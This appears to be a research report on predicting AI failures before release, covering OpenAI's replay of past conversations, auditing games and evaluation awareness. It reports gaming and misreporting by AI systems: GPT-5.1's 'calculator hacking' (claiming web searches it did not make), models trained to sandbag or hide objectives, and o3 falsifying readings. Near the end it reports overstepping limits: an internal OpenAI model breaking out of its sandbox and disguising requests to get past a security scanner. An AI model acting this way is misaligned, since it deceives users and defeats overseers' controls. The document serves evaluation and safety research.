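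For some decisions, how often a failure occurs hardly matters. People who want weapons recipes will search for weaknesses just as testers do, and a single case of an agent wiping a company's data can do enough harm to matter. But a developer deciding whether to delay a release over bad medication advice would want to know whether to expect ten cases or ten thousand. Estimating that requires prompts drawn from real use, such as the past conversations that OpenAI replays with new models, and even then the developer can measure only failures common enough to appear in the sample.

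## Replaying past conversations to predict a new model's failures

A company whose chatbot is already in use has a huge supply of realistic prompts in its users' past conversations. OpenAI replays some of these conversations with an unreleased model and counts the bad replies, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues compared these counts with how the same models behaved after release. Their study is the most direct check so far of whether better testing before a release can predict later failures.

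### The five steps

Suppose OpenAI is about to release model X as the successor to model Y.

1. Sample: the team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. Regenerate: X writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Audit: an automated search goes through X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
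4. Freeze: the team adds any new kind to its list and fixes the instructions that an AI grader will use for each kind. The share of X's replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. Compare: after the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of X's real replies.

If a user asked GPT-5.2 to check a sum in February, for example, GPT-5.4 receives the same conversation up to that request and writes its own answer. OpenAI doesn't have to invent prompts or guess which subjects will cause trouble. It can test more situations by replaying more conversations, which takes computing power but little extra staff time. The replays also resemble real use, since GPT-5.2 classified them as tests no more often than it did real conversations.

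The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four GPT-5 series models that reason before answering. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team removed identifying details. The team also left out business accounts, programmers' use through the API and any conversation with an attached file, so the results may not hold for those uses.

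The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as misreporting what a tool returned, and for these the grader also read the model's chain of thought.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the grader is accurate. If it misses half of all cases both before and after the release, the two figures will still match.

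### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, introduced a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking. The model used its browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says the model told users it had run a web search. The sum might be right, but a user who believes it came from the web will also believe it has a source.

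OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, so training had presumably rewarded the model for using the browser whether or not it looked anything up. The behaviour resembles o3's invented actions but is harder to catch. o3 claimed to have used tools it didn't have, whereas GPT-5.1 did use the browser, so it would have passed a test that only checked whether a tool had run.

Calculator hacking was also common in GPT-5.1. It had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour studied in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI measured made-up facts in GPT-5.4 at 322 per 100,000 replies, so calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 must have occurred in more than about 1 in 310 replies. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts deception of all kinds at 7.7% of GPT-5.1's replies in real traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's. Calculator hacking probably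 accounts for part of that difference, but the card gives no separate figure for it.

The retrospective audit would have exposed calculator hacking before the release, but the behaviour was common enough to be easy to find. It occurred in more than 3 of every 1,000 replies, so a replay of 100,000 conversations would contain over 300 examples. Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence" from one relatively common failure. A failure a hundred times rarer would leave about three examples, and nobody has shown that the audit would find them.

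For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. It concluded that no new kind occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit finds every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and the only evidence for that is calculator hacking.

A longer testing period might not have caught calculator hacking. OpenAI had plenty of GPT-5 conversations to replay before it released GPT-5.1, but replaying them wasn't yet part of its release process. It first piloted the method in a release with GPT-5.4.

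### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The team registered its first forecasts with an outside archive in early March 2026, around the time of GPT-5.4's release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. The measurements from real use covered the second and third weeks after the release, and nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April. The team therefore made the revised forecasts without having seen the results, although GPT-5.4 had been public for more than six weeks.

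The table gives nine of the 20 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
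| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method was most accurate in forecasting how often the model would misreport what tools did. This behaviour became about three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the measured rate. OpenAI reports that the median error across the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

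The team also compared the replays with one of OpenAI's standard tests for harmful content, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

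Results on difficult prompts can be a misleading guide to real use. In tests for help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 failed on 4.1% of difficult prompts, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5. But in real use the failure rate fell from 35 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 20 with GPT-5.1, and the replays had predicted a fall. A model can do worse on the prompts its predecessors failed on and still do better on ordinary prompts, which are far more common.

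The gap between 92% and 54% is weaker evidence for the replays than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't show any change. Without extremism, the replays were right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Nine of the 13 cases also came from the earlier models, for which the team made its predictions in retrospect. When small changes are included, the replays got the direction right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%).

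Williams and colleagues also converted GPT-5.4's scores on difficult prompts into forecasts of rates, and the replay forecasts were closer to the actual rates in 6 of 9 categories. This advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and they don't treat it as confirmed because they had corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the results.

Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 was much harder to beat. The replays came closer in 11 of 20 categories but did no better on the overall score that the team had chosen in advance. Based on the published rates, the median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. The worst error from assuming no change was a factor of about 5, while the replays' forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

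Williams and colleagues offer two reasons. Many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours a forecast of no change, and the replays had a built-in bias that mattered most where rates had changed little. The replays were more accurate than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

Before a release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change, only where the forecast differs from the current rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five got the direction right. The other three, for harassment, made-up facts and calculator hacking, predicted an improvement, but all three behaviours became more common. This comparison is harsher than the team's own check on direction, which compared one replay with another so that any constant bias cancelled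 out. But it shows what can happen if a developer takes a forecast at face value.

The errors also tended to be underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. The five forecasts for GPT-5.4 that were off by more than a factor of two were all too low.

One of these was emotional reliance. In the system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI published early estimates from the replays that implied a fall from about 16 to about 10 such replies per 100,000. The company took them as a sign that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". The rate measured after release was 32 per 100,000. That is only about 1 reply in 3,000, but about 320,000 in every billion.

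### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people's old conversations differ from the ones they have with the new model. To separate the two, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. The error then splits into two factors, with every rate being GPT-5.4's:

forecast / real rate = (replay of GPT-5.2's conversations / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

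The first factor is the effect of using old conversations, and the second is the effect of replaying them imperfectly. If old conversations raise the estimate by 50% and imperfect replay halves it, the forecast is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the real rate, which looks fairly accurate because the two errors partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since dealt with. The forecast for calculator hacking may have been affected most because that behaviour depends on the browser tool, and a small difference in how the tool works could change how often the model misuses it.

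This is encouraging, since engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. But the factor of 2.5 is a calculation of what a perfect replay would have achieved, and OpenAI has not yet published new blind forecasts for chat to confirm it. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" when using it for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, because replays of GPT-5.4 still gave different rates from that model's real use. OpenAI has kept using the method, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* mentions a simulation for that model with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where OpenAI must also imitate the agent's tools.

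The team drew its old conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use and smooth out seasonal changes, but it now thinks the most recent ones might have been better. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Collecting conversations over a longer period could therefore make a forecast worse.

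### Single replies and rare failures

Each replay ends after one new reply. If the new model praises a reckless plan, the replay doesn't show what it would say if the user returned more determined. Any earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, so the replay also doesn't show how the new model would respond after its own mistakes. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That may be because the grader judges only the final reply, and most of the 20 behaviours can appear in a single reply.

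OpenAI doesn't expect the method, as used in the study, to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain one example on average, and by the rule of three, a replay would need about 600,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A failure slightly rarer than this could still happen almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

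Some failures may need much larger samples or a different method. A million replays would have about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and then correcting for the resulting bias, much as importance sampling does, but they have not tested this. Their approach wouldn't help with a failure that depends on a new feature, because no past conversation used it.

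The grader could also become less reliable. To recognise that a model presented a guess as a fact, it often needs a chain of thought that shows the model was guessing. If later models reveal less in their reasoning, the grader may miss more cases both before and after release, and the forecasts would still look accurate. This concern became more practical in September 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

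### Public conversations and outside testers

Outside testers can't replay ChatGPT users' private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let the researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply, and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

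Predictions from WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They are useful for spotting large problems but not for ranking two similar models on a particular behaviour.

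Outsiders usually can't read the chain of thought either, so the team repeated the grading without it. For behaviours the grader normally judges with the help of the reasoning, the average error rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar test that added o3 and GPT-5, and the error rose from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled without the reasoning, as one would expect, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

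Replaying requests from WildChat also led GPT-5.1 to show calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in real use. The original chats were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, years before this behaviour arose, so old and fairly ordinary requests were enough to reveal it. Outsiders with access to GPT-5.1 before its release could in principle have found it this way, although Sheahan and Carroll already knew what to look for.

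Other results are weaker. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so some could be very inaccurate. The errors were far larger for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as misreporting what tools did or falsely claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. People who agree to publish their chats may also avoid the private subjects on which a chatbot can do the most harm.

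Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios to test a model's behaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Both rankings may reflect a general tendency to behave well or, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge, common faults such as hallucination. GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model, and some of the models it judged were OpenAI's. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

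This method is practical for an outside group because it is fast. The group can prepare the prompts and grading instructions in advance, and if the developer lets it send 100,000 requests, it could probably finish within the week or so that outsiders often get. It would still depend on the developer to find out whether its forecasts were right. So far OpenAI has made that check only for its own models, using WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with earlier OpenAI models. Nobody has shown that WildChat predicts the failures of another company's chatbot equally well.

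### What a replay might have shown about GPT-4o

Nobody has published results from replaying past conversations with HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, so we can only infer whether the method would have flagged it.

HH would almost certainly have flattered people in the replays. Its flattery was common in answers to ordinary messages, and a single reply was often enough to show it. The grader would not have needed a chain of thought, because the praise was in the answer. OpenAI also had recent conversations to replay.

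Whether anyone would have noticed depends on what the grader was checking for. The 20 categories in the 2026 study do not include sycophancy. The nearest are emotional reliance and a mental health category for replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. HH's praise for a soggy cereal cafe fits neither. The forecasts for these two categories were also among the method's failures with GPT-5.4. Both rates rose by a factor of about 1.5 or more, and for both, the replays were less accurate than assuming no change.

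The audit for unlisted misbehaviour might have filled the gap, but an AI auditor could easily mistake warm praise for good manners, particularly if its own training had rewarded such praise. It would have been more likely to notice the problem if OpenAI had asked it to compare HH's replies with several older models' replies to the same messages.

A replay with a sycophancy grader would probably have flagged HH before it reached any users. But OpenAI could have learned much the same thing by grading HH's replies from the A/B test it had already run, as it later did with GPT-5.

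## What deeper access reveals, and models that recognise a test

Outsiders can replay public conversations just by sending a model prompts and reading its answers. Some failures are very hard to detect from answers alone, so testers who suspect them need deeper access. For example, a model that underperforms on purpose looks like a weaker model, and one that behaves well because it has recognised a test looks like a well-behaved model.

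### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and treat information about the model separately. The table follows their scheme and adds a last row from Brundage and colleagues.

| What testers get | What it lets them do |
|---|---|
| Answers only (black-box) | Send prompts and judge the replies |
| Chain of thought (black-box) | Tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a real lack of ability |
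| A version without safeguards (black-box) | Measure what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards |
| Word probabilities, and permission to train the model further (grey-box) | Estimate rare answers from fewer samples, and bring out abilities the model doesn't show |
| Weights and all internal activity (white-box) | Look inside the model for signs of lying, and alter its activity to see what changes |
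| Training data and the developer's own test results | Work out what the model may have learned, and find gaps in earlier tests |
| Staff interviews and internal records | Check how the company makes its safety decisions |

Deeper access can sometimes replace a lot of testing. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening its answer to some request with a word that leads to dangerous advice. A tester who sees only answers needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing that opening, while one who can read the probabilities needs a single query, provided they know which word to look for.

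Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels. The lowest gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a small update. The middle level adds grey-box access and more information, for models that are a large step up from earlier ones. The highest gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer the middle level now. As of January 2026, outside evaluators did not appear to have tried white-box access on any model whose weights are private.

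Companies have reasons to limit access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of safeguards, and a model's word probabilities alone can help a competitor work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work on the company's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can measure the value of access by planting a flaw in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. They call this an auditing game. The best-known example is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic.

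The flaw concerned the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing dozens of supposed quirks in such programs, then trained it to exploit those quirks and hide this. A user might have noticed chocolate in an unsuitable recipe or a film recommendation at the end of an unrelated answer, without seeing the connection.

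Four teams looked for the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed had the least access and could only send prompts, while a team with the weights and training data succeeded (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

This evidence is striking but limited, since it comes from one model and the teams' skills may have differed. The training data was also unusually revealing because it included documents that described the quirks outright, so a team that searched it could read about them. A real developer's data would rarely contain such documents.

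People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. More effort with the same access therefore helped a good deal, and running the agents in parallel meant that it need not have taken many more days. The agents' most useful tools were those that searched the training data and those that read the model's internal activity. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate elsewhere may be lower.

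Small differences in training can change which methods work. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Two ways of prompting the original model to write as someone other than the assistant had revealed something about its quirks, one in 1.2% of samples and the other in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the copy. One pattern of internal activity appeared whenever the copy showed its quirks, but nobody has tested whether an auditor who didn't know the model's secret would have understood what the pattern meant.

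### Fourteen hidden behaviours

AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to confess to it. Some flatter everyone, while others have a narrower habit, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After questioning a model, it could make ten guesses at the behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success.

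| Added to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second AI model that writes varied prompts for the target to answer as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, Anthropic's scenario-testing tool | 30.9% |
| Internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

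Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped with some models, but never as much as the best black-box tools. Steering the models towards honesty did harm, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on those supposed faults.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent that used it. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. In another case, the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests. A reading of the model's internals pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

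These results complicate the lesson from Marks and colleagues. White-box access may be necessary for finding some flaws, but auditors also need practice in interpreting what they find. Charnock and colleagues similarly point out that evaluators usually need more time to use extra kinds of access. A company that gave outsiders access to its model's internals three days before launch might learn little from it.

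The way the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is far from the strongest model now available, so a stronger one might do better with every tool.

### The UK institute's sandbagging game

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game the UK AI Security Institute ran to see whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a particular trigger, and the other three did not sandbag. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

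| Phase | What the auditors could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Read transcripts, try prompts, examine internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Two | Also train the models on a few correct answers | A further 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

After phase one, the auditors suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers, and had learned to imitate a real, weaker model so its mistakes looked natural. For example, when asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it ignored that there were five trombones and answered 8 instead of 11.

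The auditors had the weights throughout, and one of their methods did point to Cedar. This was a probe, a simple detector trained to recognise deception in a model's internal activity. But probes also raised false alarms on honest models, so the team didn't rely on them.

The auditors detected Cedar's sandbagging once they were allowed to train the models. Its scores rose sharply after they trained it on one correct worked answer. Oak, the other sandbagging model, held back only on hacking exercises. The auditors trained it on other tasks, saw no improvement, and lowered their estimate that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. The extra tests therefore led them to clear a model they had correctly suspected in phase one.

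The auditors ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would probably have exposed Oak. Training Yew, an honest model, would probably have made the auditors less suspicious of it, but they never got to that either. Those two corrections would have raised the score to four out of five. The researchers knew the answers when they did this analysis, but it is still good evidence for longer testing. More hours would have helped because the auditors now had the right kind of access, whereas in phase one they had twice as many hours without it and did worse.

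Training on correct answers also raised some honest models' scores, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers train models this way when measuring what they can do. Outside testers could do the same, but only with grey-box access.

### Evidence lost among thousands of transcripts

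Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs on its models before release. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. The researchers then used Petri to question them and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who has a similar role in real audits had two hours to review the results and correctly identified all five models.

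Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of them into one report. The averages hid the difference because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by briefly reading the transcripts with the worst scores, which helped more than generating another thousand transcripts would have.

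These saboteurs were easy to catch, since one of them wrote of its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) covers a harder task, in which people examined records of research projects for planted sabotage. Across 104 audits, the probability that an auditor rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one was 0.588, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The auditors had logs of file changes and commands, but no complete record of the reasoning behind the work. It is unclear whether that record would have helped them.

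### When more queries can replace access

Charnock and colleagues think one kind of access usually can't make up for the lack of another. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditors' size, how much of a model's internals the auditors could read, and how many queries they could make.

Whether more queries, deeper access or a larger auditing network helped most depended on the task. More queries and larger auditing networks mattered most for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. Internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to the first layer of internal activity was crucial, while more queries helped modestly. With kinds of lies the auditor hadn't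 trained on, more access sometimes didn't help, but a larger auditing network did.

Two of the three tasks used very small models, and the auditors learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors often lack. Still, the pattern fits the earlier cases. Running more trials measures a visible failure more precisely, but if the model or its developer is concealing something, extra trials may produce the same misleading answer.

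### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws can be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them through a short period of extra training, which can leave recognisable traces inside the model. The auditors also know that a flaw has been planted, whereas before a real release nobody can tell them whether there is anything to find.

In other ways the games are harder, because the AuditBench models had learned not to confess to their behaviour, whereas nobody trained GPT-4o to conceal its flattery or o3 to conceal its invented actions. The AuditBench agent still reliably identified the flattering models by chatting with them, because they flattered people in ordinary answers. This supports the view that OpenAI could have found GPT-4o's flattery without deeper access if somebody had been looking for it.

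The sandbagging game is further from any known natural case. Its models had learned directly when to hold back. Taylor and colleagues say that a model that began sandbagging on its own might have to reason about when to do it, which could leave evidence in its chain of thought for testers to find. They say such a model might also resist the training that exposed Cedar.

The detection rates therefore aren't reliable estimates of the chance of catching a real flaw. The experiments are more useful for comparing methods on the same models, although the ranking can change when researchers plant the flaw differently.

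### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they showed a separate copy of the model a whole conversation and asked whether the conversation was a test. Second, they searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, they searched the chain of thought for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

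| Conversations | Judged to be a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays of real use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

When the model recognised a test, it often did so from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

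If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, repeating the test adds little. Let p be the rate of failure when the model doesn't recognise a test, and r the share of trials in which it does. In the worst case, where it never fails after recognising one:

failure rate in the test = p × (1 − r)

Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary uses, but recognises 99% of test trials and never shows the failure in those. The failure then appears in only 1 of every 100,000 test trials, and testers need about 300,000 trials instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Under the rule of three, seeing no failures in 3,000 trials suggests a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but with 99% recognition the true rate in ordinary use could be as high as 1 in 10. If the model recognises every trial, running more trials will not reveal the failure.

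GPT-5.2 may be far from this worst case. It could identify nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned being in an alignment test far less often. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. More realistic tests, such as replays of real conversations, would reduce the problem, whatever its size.

A model can become more aware during training that it is being tested, even when nobody trains it to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined checkpoints from a stage of o3's training that aimed only to improve its abilities. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Earlier work had found that these thoughts affected how often o3 misbehaved. They don't always make it behave better, and in many of the tests o3 still misbehaved at a high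 rate while reasoning about who might be checking.

In one test, o3 has to record readings that exceed a limit and is under pressure to falsify them. A late checkpoint from that stage misbehaved in 95.2% of runs, and the released model in 0.7%. Over the same period, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. More runs would make the 0.7% more precise, but neither they nor access to the chain of thought would be enough to settle that question in this case.

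### Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research had already raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have come partly from recognising tests. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because its existing tests would have revealed little about a model so alert to being tested, and it lacked the time to develop better ones. More time would have helped only if Apollo had used it to develop those tests.

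According to the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic used its access to the model's internals to inhibit the activity that represents being in a test, then repeated its automated audits and its tests for deception, sycophancy and misconduct by agents. If a model behaves much worse with that activity inhibited, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. If it behaves the same, the ordinary results are more believable. Anthropic also estimated how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it, which nobody can learn from the chain of thought alone.

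The method's results are uncertain because altering a model's internal activity can produce behaviour that the normal model would never show, as the false confessions in AuditBench demonstrate. Based on all its tests, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5, though Opus 4.6 was better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors detecting them.

### Reviews that don't wait for a release

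Testers could use the time between launches for experiments that take months to design, which won't fit into the week before a launch. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of whole companies. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as how managers make safety decisions, and would do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated checks would cover what changes from day to day. The audits would include models that only the company's staff use, since these can cause harm too.

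For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed internal models at four AI companies in early 2026. It argues for periodic reviews that aren't tied to releases, which give evaluators time to learn a company's systems and build reusable tests. These reviews can't replace checks on each new model, because a company may train and release a model with a new flaw between reviews.

Outsiders would also need enough freedom to follow up on what they find. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. A longer visit under the same terms would still not have let them test the main model.

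## Agents that act in real computer systems

Most of the failures described so far were in text a model wrote, which does no harm until somebody believes or acts on it. But an agent can delete a file, send a message or change a website before anyone has seen what it is doing.

### What short tests leave out

In tests, an agent often gets a clean copy of a project, one clear instruction and tools that work. At a real company, it may find a password left in a file, or a database that holds the only copy of customers' records. The user's instructions may conflict with the project's documentation, and a service the agent needs may be down. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

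Real jobs can also be much longer than tests. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step. Harm would occur in about 0.5% of 50-step tests and about 39% of 5,000-step jobs. If the chance is the same at every step, a hundred short tests are as good as one long one. But if the agent misbehaves only after an hour of failed attempts, or once it has lost track of an early instruction, no number of 50-step tests will reveal it. Testers then need longer runs, but not necessarily a longer testing period.

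### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI let a limited group of people inside the company use it and monitored what it did. The model soon misbehaved in ways the company's evaluations had not shown.

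In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's own instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Its sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, was supposed to block outside access. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its entry. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

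In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve itself. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what the scanner was looking for and carried on. It said, both to the user and in its chain of thought, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

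The first failure took only an hour, so finding it didn't require months of testing. It required a run that continued past the point where earlier models stopped, with two conflicting instructions. OpenAI calls the speedrun task an internal evaluation, so the behaviour did appear in a test, though one meant to measure research ability. The failure also depended on a sandbox weakness that nobody knew about, which is hard to include in a test on purpose. Testers can plant a known weakness to see whether the model will use it, but this won't show what other weaknesses the model might find.

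OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause the work and alert the user, and it gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

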